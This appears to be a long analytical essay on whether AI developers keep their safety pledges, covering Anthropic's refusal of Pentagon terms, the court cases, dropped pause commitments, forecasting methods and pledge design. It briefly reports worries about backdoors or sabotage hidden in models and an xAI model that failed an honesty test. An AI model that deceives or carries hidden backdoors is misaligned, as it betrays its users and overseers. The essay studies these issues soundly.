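Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national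 security systems. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official running the negotiations, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said the deal respected three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract wording it published is weaker. It permits use for all lawful purposes, and it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where human control is required by law, regulation or policy that the Pentagon itself writes. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

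Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. That was harsh, since OpenAI had put some limits in writing. But Anthropic wanted limits that would still apply if policy changed, and OpenAI accepted one that the government can alter.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. If officials followed his January order, Google and xAI have probably accepted the "any lawful use" wording in any contract they have signed since.

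### The government's case

The government's best argument is that a president should decide how the government uses AI, because voters can remove a president who misuses it but not the head of a software company. In April, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

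The argument also has a practical side. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it was a bad offer to make to an army, because no general would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone.

The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons operating without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two clauses would have barely restricted what it wanted to do. The dispute was more about whether a supplier may write the rules than about the uses.

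None of this explains why the Pentagon needed to do more than switch to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. The Pentagon based the designation on distrust. In a four-page memo, Michael argued that a hostile supplier could hide biases or backdoors in a model, or disable it during a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though nothing in the record shows that the company tried to stop it.

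### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws that Congress passed to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the penalties for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend its designation during the case |
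| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds its designation by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She compared the government's explanation with the record. The Pentagon had cleared and praised Anthropic for two years under the same restrictions, and by the time of her ruling it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

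Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare Anthropic the penalties if it accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, and nothing suggests he would have imposed the penalties anyway. Part of her reasoning therefore goes too far, because she concluded from a later government filing that accepting the terms would not have spared the company.

The appeals court gave much more weight to the government's judgment. It first refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government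 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The judges disagree mainly about whether a supplier's open disagreement is evidence that it might sabotage its product. Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new one. Some risk remains because Anthropic trains the next model and tests can miss things, but the same is true of every developer, including those whose staff don't voice their objections. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

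### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

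The Pentagon has carried out its threat to stop using Claude. It had given itself 180 days from early March, but it was still moving classified work to other suppliers in mid-September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In October, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs the Pentagon's Maven platform, said that the switch was complete and had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir sells the platform, so he had a commercial interest in saying this. Maven had included Claude eight years after Google's staff forced Google to leave the programme.

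The rest of the government has been friendlier to Anthropic. By April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it.

### Why this limit held

Anthropic thus gave up one promise when competition made it harder to keep, but kept another despite government pressure. Possible explanations to test are differences in how hard each promise was to keep, how clearly it was defined, how much staff and the public supported it, and whether Anthropic could go to court to defend it.

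Keeping the two limits required no research or new safeguards. Anthropic only had to leave in place two clauses that were already in a contract when the pressure began. Keeping the pause commitment, however, might have stopped its main business for years.

But refusing the Pentagon could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract, which was worth at most \$100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a large figure, and the March injunction limited the damage. Still, Hegseth had spelled out the threat two days before the company refused, so it knew roughly what it was risking. Cost is a reason to keep the limits rather than the pause only because a pause could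 have cost even more.

The limits were also clearer, because outsiders can tell whether a company has signed away a prohibition without a biology trial or capability test. But clarity is not enough to preserve a limit, since OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare", which was about as clear as a ban can be. Anthropic's limits were also not perfectly clear, since the two sides spent three months exchanging drafts.

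Anthropic had unusually broad support. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief on its side, and so did former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. The docket shows one outside brief for the Pentagon. Most of this support came after Anthropic had refused, though the company could have expected some of it. The pause commitment had far fewer defenders outside the AI safety community. Google's experience suggests such support can fade, since its staff won the weapons pledge in 2018 but could not save it in 2025.

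Access to courts helped Anthropic hold out. It won an injunction 27 days after the first penalties, whereas a developer that loses customers to a careless rival usually has nobody to sue. But suing was risky, as the appeals court showed. Brazil's grain traders also had a case pending, but they left the soy pact before the ruling.

Anthropic most likely kept its word because doing so only required declining to sign something, and because everyone would have seen it give in. The courts then limited the consequences of its refusal. By contrast, it had rewritten the pause commitment on its own schedule, with its own explanation and without an outside deadline. This is one company in one dispute, so it is weak evidence for any general rule.

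Anthropic also held on to quite little. It had already conceded most of its other restrictions, and the Pentagon lost a supplier but kept the ability to do both things Anthropic refused. Even so, the case suggests that Google was not forced to give up its ban on weapons, since it did so under much less visible pressure than Anthropic withstood a year later.

### Rivalry with China as a reason

Google did not name China in its 2025 explanation, but few readers would have thought it meant another country. Google could have supported its appeal to rivalry with China with specific evidence, but it did not say which foreign system worried it, what that system could do, or how its own pledge prevented a response.

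The rivalry also predated Google's pledge. China's government had published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 eleven months earlier, in July 2017. Google could have cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had released a cheap and impressive model two weeks before the change, but it didn't. The model was real evidence that Chinese companies were catching up, though a good chatbot is weak evidence about weapons.

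The argument has a serious version. If Chinese weapons could choose targets faster than people can react, an army that waited for human approval might lose, and a refusal by the best American developers to help would make that more likely. The evidence for such a threat may be secret and so hard for a company to publish, though officials could show it to Congress. But this version justifies only work on particular weapons, not surveillance of Americans at home, which was half of what Anthropic refused.

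A company can accept the rivalry and still keep its limits. Amodei opened his February statement by arguing that AI should help democracies defeat their autocratic adversaries, but he refused the two uses. The Pentagon based its case against Anthropic on distrust of the company and the needs of current operations. An actual war is a more specific justification than a race, and the appeals court took it seriously. But a war is a reason to want a dependable supplier, and the Pentagon had several.

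Companies can cite the AI race in general terms indefinitely. But if tension with China were really their reason for loosening a pledge, they should tighten it again when the tension eases.

In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

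There is no public sign that Google has restored its list or OpenAI its old ban. It would be unfair to read much into this, because the agreement is vague and only weeks old, and China had proposed new export controls on AI in October. The Pentagon's continued exclusion of Anthropic is more telling, because Bessent's description of the deal comes close to one of the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop. Easing tension with China would not settle that dispute, because the Pentagon's stated objection was to a supplier setting the limit.

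## How to forecast which AI commitments will hold

Within three days in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and refused to drop its two limits on military use. A forecaster who had asked only whether Anthropic keeps its promises would have been wrong about one of them. It is better to forecast one commitment at a time, in five steps:

1. Name the exact commitment and decide what would count as a lapse.
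2. Find out when keeping it becomes costly.
3. Choose a comparison group of pledges with known outcomes.
4. Adjust for the ways this pledge differs from that group.
5. State what evidence would change the estimate.

### The exact promise and its cost

A single policy can contain promises of very different strength, so each needs its own forecast. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain its current protections whatever its rivals do and to publish regular risk reports. The policy also includes goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" and delays that depend on competitors.

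Forecasters should also count a rewrite as a lapse if it weakens a company's commitment. Otherwise, a company could avoid visibly breaking a promise by editing it before it falls due. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. One critic in the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a promise to pause is no commitment at all if the company can change it at any time. That goes a little too far, since a public rewrite somewhat reduces trust in the company and gives critics a chance to object.

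The second step matters because a forecaster can learn very little from a pledge that has never required a sacrifice. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be serious about a pledge or to want only the publicity. Both kinds of developer would keep the pledge while it requires no sacrifice, so years of keeping it leave the odds even. Suppose also that when keeping the pledge does require a sacrifice, a serious developer would keep it 80% of the time and the other kind 20% of the time. If the developer keeps the pledge through one such test, the chance that it is serious rises from 50% to 80%.

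Anthropic's pause commitment stood for 29 months, and the company never paused under it. That period gave some evidence about the pledge's wording and popularity, but hardly any about what Anthropic would do when the commitment required a pause.

### Choosing a comparison group

The share of pledges that companies keep depends enormously on which pledges are counted.

| Pledges | What counts as keeping them | Share kept |
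|---|---|---|
| Cage-free egg pledges due by 2024, worldwide | Finished by July 2025 | 92% |
| The same, North America only | Finished by July 2025 | 77% |
| Corporate emissions targets for 2020 | Company reported success | 61% |
| AI companies' promise at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework | Published by late 2025 | 60% |
| Pause pledges at four large AI developers | Not weakened by June 2026 | 0% |

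The compliance rate for even a single promise can depend on how partial compliance is counted. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories as having published a framework and two more, IBM and Samsung, as having published something related but narrower. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts those two as failures, along with all three Chinese signatories, which gives a rate of 60%. Counting IBM and Samsung as successes gives 70%.

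The rate falls much further if companies must meet every part of the commitment to count. The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, reported in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had not done so. Later counts also include companies that missed the deadline, such as xAI, which published its full framework six months late.

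The best comparisons for an AI commitment are pledges that require the same kind of sacrifice, even if they come from another industry. A promise to publish a document resembles the Seoul promise, but a company that promises to stop developing its main product is closer to BP, which abandoned its promise to pump less oil.

The closest comparison for a pause pledge is the four that developers have already weakened. None of the four held, but four cases are too few to conclude that the chance is zero. A common rule of thumb for small samples is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts the chance that a pledge will hold at one in six, or about 17%. This estimate is shaky because the four developers were watching each other and may amount to fewer than four independent cases.

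### The White House commitments

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises examines eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights, and label AI-generated sound and images.

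*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Each indicator is worth one point or none. Two of the researchers separately scored 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

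The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A table in one version of the paper lists that average as 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the table but is listed among the zeros in the introduction.

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so they treated anything undisclosed as not done. Yet the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons to say little about security. The 17% score therefore reflects how little outsiders can confirm, and the companies' real security may be much better.

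The scoring can also be too generous. Labelling AI-generated content got the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The average among the eight that do was 84%. Meta's work with two child safety organisations earned it a point for protecting children, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but these reports also serve as advertising.

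Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The forum may help its members comply, but they are also the companies most likely to have models the commitments apply to and staff to write about them.

The 52% figure helps forecast whether outsiders will be able to confirm that a company has carried out part of a vague promise. It is a poor guide to what a company will do when keeping a promise hurts its business, because the study didn't test how the companies behaved under pressure. The study also can't show what they would have done without the commitments.

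### A worked forecast for a pause pledge

Suppose a developer promises to pause if one of its models crosses a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready, and a forecaster wants to know whether the promise will hold for two years. The numbers below are illustrative.

The forecaster puts the chance that a model crosses the threshold at 60%. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are late. If both happen, there is an 80% chance that a rival is close enough to overtake the developer during a pause. Multiplying the three gives a 24% chance of a hard test.

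The forecaster then assumes that the developer would keep its pledge in 20% of such cases, slightly above the rule of thumb. The chance that the developer faces a hard test and passes is 24% × 20%, or about 5%, and the chance that it faces one and fails is about 19%. For simplicity, the forecaster also assumes that the developer would always pause if no rival were close.

The developer then has an 81% chance of getting through the two years without breaking its pledge, mostly because it probably won't face a hard choice in that time. If it did face one, the chance of breaking the pledge would be 80%.

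The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Range tried | Chance of a hard test passed | Chance of a hard test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model crosses the threshold | 60% | 40–80% | 3–6% | 13–26% |
| Safeguards are late | 50% | 25–75% | 2–7% | 10–29% |
| A rival is close | 80% | 60–100% | 4–6% | 14–24% |
| Developer keeps the pledge anyway | 20% | 5–50% | 1–12% | 12–23% |

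The chance that a pledge passes a hard test varies about tenfold, and the developer's willingness to keep the pledge has by far the largest effect on it. Unfortunately, willingness is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Late safeguards have the largest effect on the chance of a broken pledge. Outsiders can learn more in advance about whether safeguards will be late, since some developers publish their safety goals and progress.

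Each probability must assume that the earlier events have happened, because the same fast progress across the industry would bring the threshold closer, leave less time for safeguards and keep rivals near. A forecaster who ignored this and used 60%, 30% and 50% would put the chance of a hard test at 9% instead of 24%.

The chance that a rival is close enough to overtake also depends on how long the pause lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the Anthropic chief executive's view that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". A developer with a three-month lead could stop for six weeks and still be ahead, but it would almost certainly lose its lead if it paused for a year.

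The calculation leaves out the possibility that the developer weakens the pledge before any test arrives, as Anthropic did. If the chance of that is 40%, the chance that the original pledge survives two years unbroken falls from 81% to 48%. This is a much larger effect than that of any change in the table, so anyone forecasting an AI pledge should first estimate the chance that the developer will weaken it.

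The last step is to write down what would change these numbers. If the developer finished most of its safeguards early and the chance of late safeguards fell to 10%, the chance that it would face and fail a hard test would drop to about 4%. If the developer carried out a costly pause, that would be a reason to raise the 20%. Anthropic's six-week training delay is some evidence of this kind, but it mainly concerns short delays.

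A claimed delay is hard to verify. Two readers of StanislavKrym's post discussed the problem without any inside evidence. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. The other replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay.

### Reports compared with pauses

A reporting duty works differently from a pause commitment. Suppose the same developer promises a risk report every six months and has a 95% chance of publishing each one on time. The chance that it publishes all four reports due in two years on time is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81%.

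That is the same headline figure as for the pause pledge before allowing for rewrites, but it means something different because the reporting duty falls due four times whatever happens. That gives the forecaster four pieces of evidence, while the pause pledge will probably produce none. A missed report is also easy to see, and the developer can correct it a week later.

A developer has little reason to stop publishing reports, since they take only some staff time and perhaps cause some embarrassment. The risk is that the reports become less informative while still appearing on schedule. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has an outside party review each year whether it has followed its main procedures. This gives some protection, but a developer can follow every procedure and still publish a vague report.

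### Differences from eggs and emissions

The fourth step is to adjust for how AI pledges differ from the older ones. Some differences make a lapse more likely, and others make it less likely.

Most AI pledges depend on trigger conditions instead of dates, and developers usually decide for themselves whether those conditions have been met. This makes the share of pledges kept look higher, and it probably also makes developers less likely to keep them.

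In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three cases in which a developer judged its own compliance. The article presents The Midas Project's own findings, so it is a critic's account, but the details are specific enough for others to check.

- **xAI** set a rule against releasing a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not apply to a model made for coding. A later model scored 49%.
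- **OpenAI** rated a coding model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. On page 29 of its safety report, it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.
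- **Google** released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system and at first relied on safety tests of an older model. It later said it had done additional tests. A week after the release, it announced a new model that Gallagher suspects had been running the system all along.

Each of these companies interpreted its rules to allow the release, and none announced that it was breaking a promise. A promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by a given date is much harder to reinterpret.

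Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. If these evaluators are free to publish their disagreements, a developer would find it harder to misjudge, in its own favour, whether a commitment's trigger has been met.

Keeping an AI pledge can also cost much more than keeping other corporate pledges. A grocer can calculate roughly what cage-free eggs will cost, and that amount is limited. But a developer that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the whole economy may see no limit to what a pause could cost. This makes developers more likely to break pledges to pause, but has little effect on reporting duties.

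The leading AI developers are few and closely watched. Journalists covered only three of 88 missed emissions targets, whereas The Midas Project runs a public tracker of changes to AI safety policies. Close attention makes it harder to delete a promise unnoticed, but it doesn't guarantee a penalty. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but the maximum fine is \$1 million per violation. At the revenue Gallagher reports for early 2026, Anthropic would earn that in less than half an hour.

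Dropping a safety pledge could make lawsuits costlier for a developer. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that courts often judge negligence by what comparable companies do. A safeguard that most developers adopt voluntarily can therefore become the standard for judging a developer that drops it. This gives developers a reason to keep a pledge only as long as the others keep theirs, because the standard may fall if they all drop the safeguard.

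Skilled staff have more leverage at an AI developer than shop workers have over a supermarket's egg policy. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He claims that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. Staff leverage has limits, though. Wildeford notes that Google dismissed employees who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel.

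Finally, the harm from a lapse may be far larger. This probably makes developers somewhat more careful, since many of their leaders say they fear a catastrophe. But the harm would fall mostly on other people, while the developer alone would bear the losses from a pause. The size of the harm therefore raises the standard a pledge should meet more than it raises the chance that the pledge holds. An 81% chance, which is respectable for a promise about eggs, is alarming for one that is supposed to prevent a pandemic.

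There might be no second attempt with the worst AI risks, which limits how much anyone can learn from experience. Forecasters therefore can't wait for a good sample of failures. Wildeford gives the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania as an example of a failure that regulators could learn from. Its collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law.

These differences justify a lower estimate for pause pledges than one based only on the egg and emissions figures. The close attention and the new laws probably justify a higher estimate for reporting duties.

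### A prediction from July 2024

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made an early forecast of this kind in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 July 2024. They wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power have so much leverage over developers that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier.

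They gave no date or probability, and "discarded" could mean several things. It is fairest to score the parts separately.

| Part of the prediction | What had happened by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will discard the policies | Four large developers had weakened their pause pledges, but all four still had a safety framework in mid-2026 | Half right |
| They will do it when the policies become inconvenient | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment as it approached thresholds it was not ready for | Right |
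| It will be easy | Anthropic discussed the change for about a year and lost some supporters' trust, but apparently paid no larger price | Mostly right |
| Pressure from investors and suppliers will be the cause | Anthropic blamed rivals and the difficulty of the security requirements | Unproven |

The prediction was most accurate on the most important point. A stricter version, such as "within two years, at least one leading developer will drop its promise to pause," would have come true after 19 months.

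The essay was too sweeping about the rest of the policies. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. The essay also cited Meta, which had no such policy at the time and seemed not to suffer for it, but Meta published one about six months later.

The claim about profit is the hardest to score, because pressure from rivals is hard to separate from pressure from investors. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Investors might well punish a developer that fell behind. Anthropic's six-week delay counts against the strongest version of the claim, in which a developer must always maximise profit. The record better fits Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

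Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that AI companies' safety commitments need not be "ironclad" to influence the law, because legislators can treat what companies already do as a minimum. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union did build on the companies' frameworks. The fact that these policies are easy to discard therefore doesn't justify Hermle and Leicht's conclusion that people should pay much less attention to them.

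But Hermle and Leicht had also warned that laws based on such policies would be worse than laws written from scratch, and some evidence supports this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document instead of submitting its main policy. According to Gallagher, the document is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The voluntary policy had helped bring about the law, but the law did not make the policy's most demanding promises binding.

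## How to write a pledge that survives a crisis

The wording of a pledge can change what a company loses by dropping it, though it can't make the company want to keep it. Seven features might help: a precise action, interim reports, outside monitoring, legal force, a law that covers rivals, joint adoption, and a consequence for withdrawing. The evidence for most of them comes from comparing a few pledges that also differed in industry, cost and publicity, so a feature shared by the surviving pledges may have had little to do with their survival.

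### A precise action, reported every year

A precise pledge makes a lapse visible. The Amazon Soy Moratorium, which satellite images made easy to check, lasted almost twenty years. But BP dropped an equally precise promise within five years, and OpenAI deleted its clear ban on military use. Precision probably helps only when somebody is watching and can penalize the company for a lapse.

Companies get around a precise pledge by redefining what it covers, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model from its limit on lying. A pledge that covers every model the company trains, whatever its purpose, is harder to get around this way.

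Interim reports record a company's position before a shock arrives, as Finnair's did before the pandemic. But regular reporting does not protect a pledge if the company chooses what to report. Hundreds of companies dropped their emissions targets from a yearly questionnaire while continuing to answer it.

A pledge can make silence count as a breach by naming the figure to be published, the day it is due, and what happens if it doesn't appear. For example, it could say, "If we have not published the percentage by 31 March, we have missed the target for that year." The company can still change how it calculates the figure, unless the pledge also requires it to keep publishing the figure using the old method.

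### Outside monitoring

With an outside monitor, the company no longer decides whether it has kept its pledge. The Bangladesh Accord is the best case for outside monitoring, and the audits that preceded the Rana Plaza collapse are the best case against it. The Accord's inspections probably worked better than those audits because brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs.

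Outside tests of AI models rarely have consequences like that. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other evaluators, and identified 179 findings of significant risk that concerned identifiable models or developers. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had published and linked to the finding. By this demanding definition, a company that fixed a problem without publicly crediting the finding would count as not having responded. The companies' real record is therefore probably better, though nobody outside them can confirm it.

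A company can also weaken a monitor by limiting what it sees. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

A company can also give the monitor an easy standard to check. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent party assess whether a developer follows its own framework, and argues that this can increase compliance. It probably can, but the review is only as demanding as the framework. Gallagher expects an auditor would find that Anthropic complies with its legal framework because the document is so easy to follow.

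### Legal force, rivals and joint pledges

A legally binding pledge lets someone make the company pay for a breach, but only if the enforcer can risk a dispute with the company. The unions behind the Accord could take that risk, but the suppliers whose contracts brands broke in 2020 could not. Companies usually evade legal obligations by writing contract terms that let them out, as Kohl's did with its cancellation clause.

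A law that covers rivals removes the fear of losing customers to a less scrupulous competitor. The state egg laws are the clearest evidence for any of the seven features, because the same supermarkets obeyed them in some states while selling caged eggs in others. But politicians can suspend such a law for every company at once, as Arizona's governor did. They can also pass laws that punish companies for keeping a pledge, as Mato Grosso did to the soy traders. Companies that dislike a law can lobby politicians to do either.

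California's AI law covers most American competitors. Brookings argues that it effectively sets a national standard, because most major developers operate in the state and are unlikely to keep different safety practices elsewhere. California has much less power over developers in China. The federal government is also working against state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's December 2025 order for agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

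Companies can get some of the same protection without a law by making a pledge together, as the soy traders did. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a counterexample, because each departure made the next one easier and the alliance gave hostile officials a single target.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI developers' commitments, suggests a halfway step for measures that are costly for one developer to take alone. The developer promises to act if it gets assurance that all its frontier rivals will too, and explains what assurance it would accept. The explanation matters because without it a company can promise anything on the condition that its rivals go along, knowing that one of them never will. Anthropic's Appendix A has this problem, since one promise depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor. A condition such as "three of these four named companies" would be harder to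 use as an excuse, although it would leave the signatories exposed to the fourth.

### Why an exit should cost something

A promise with no exit can break more easily than a promise with one, even though it looks stronger. Rosendorff and Milner explained why in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), using a model in which two governments promise each other low tariffs. In any year, an industry losing to imports may put heavy pressure on one government, and neither can predict when.

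If a trade agreement has no escape clause, a government under enough pressure breaks it, its trading partner retaliates, and cooperation collapses. An escape clause lets the government raise its tariffs temporarily and then return to its commitments, if it accepts a penalty such as compensating its partner. The penalty discourages it from using the clause in ordinary years. Accepting the penalty also shows that the pressure is real and that the government intends to return.

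The same reasoning can apply to a company. Suppose a pledge costs \$10 million to keep in a normal year and \$150 million in a crisis year, and one year in five is a crisis. The trust of customers, staff and officials is worth \$30 million a year to the company. It keeps that trust if it uses an exit allowed by the pledge, but loses it permanently if it breaks the pledge.

A normal year is then worth \$20 million to the company. It can expect an average of four such years before the next crisis, worth \$80 million in total.

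| Price of using the exit | In a normal year | In a crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| No exit exists | Keeps the pledge | Breaks it for good, since keeping it would lose \$120 million now to gain \$80 million later |
| Free | Uses the exit and saves \$10 million | Uses the exit |
| \$40 million | Keeps the pledge | Uses the exit, losing \$10 million now to gain \$80 million later |
| \$120 million | Keeps the pledge | Breaks it for good, since the exit would lose \$90 million now to gain \$80 million later |

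The company with the \$40 million exit keeps its promise in about sixteen of twenty years. With no exit, it keeps the promise for about four years on average, and with a free exit it never keeps it. In practice, the free exit would be even worse, because people would soon stop trusting the company and the \$30 million would disappear. Any exit price between \$10 million and \$110 million works in this example.

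The result depends on crises passing. If four years in five were crisis years, the company could expect only a quarter of a normal year, worth \$5 million, before the next crisis. It would leave for good rather than pay \$40 million.

Anthropic's pause commitment is the best case against putting demanding conditions on an exit clause, because those conditions may have led the company to abandon the whole commitment. To use the 2024 exit clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation. It dropped the commitment without ever using the clause. It expected both the competition and the shortage of safeguards to last for years, so a temporary exit would have been of little use.

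The best supporting case among companies is Levi's. In 2020 it paid its suppliers late but guaranteed cheap loans for them in the meantime, so it got relief, gave something in return, and didn't abandon them. But one company is weak evidence for a theory about governments. A company's pledge also has no equivalent of the trading partner who can collect compensation or retaliate against a government, so the pledge has to specify who gets the money.

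A company can cheat by making the requirements for an exemption trivial, such as publishing a blog post, or by renewing a temporary exemption indefinitely. An AI developer can also decide that its model never crossed the threshold at which the pledge applies, so that it doesn't need an exemption and doesn't have to meet the requirements for one.

### What the law adds for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made parts of the voluntary system compulsory. It applies most fully to developers with more than \$500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards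 and outside assessment. The law leaves the substance to the developer, so an honest description of weak safeguards would probably satisfy it.

If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This forbids the unannounced changes that were common among emissions targets. But a developer could still weaken a safeguard, release a model, and give its reasons almost a month later. Nobody has to approve those reasons, and it would be valid to say that rivals don't do the same.

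A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to \$1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define what counts as one violation, so a court may have to decide whether a month-long breach is one violation or thirty. The protection for whistleblowers may matter more than the fine, because often only an insider could know that a developer had skipped a test. Staff who work on the most serious risks can report a breach to the attorney general, and the law bars the developer from punishing them for it.

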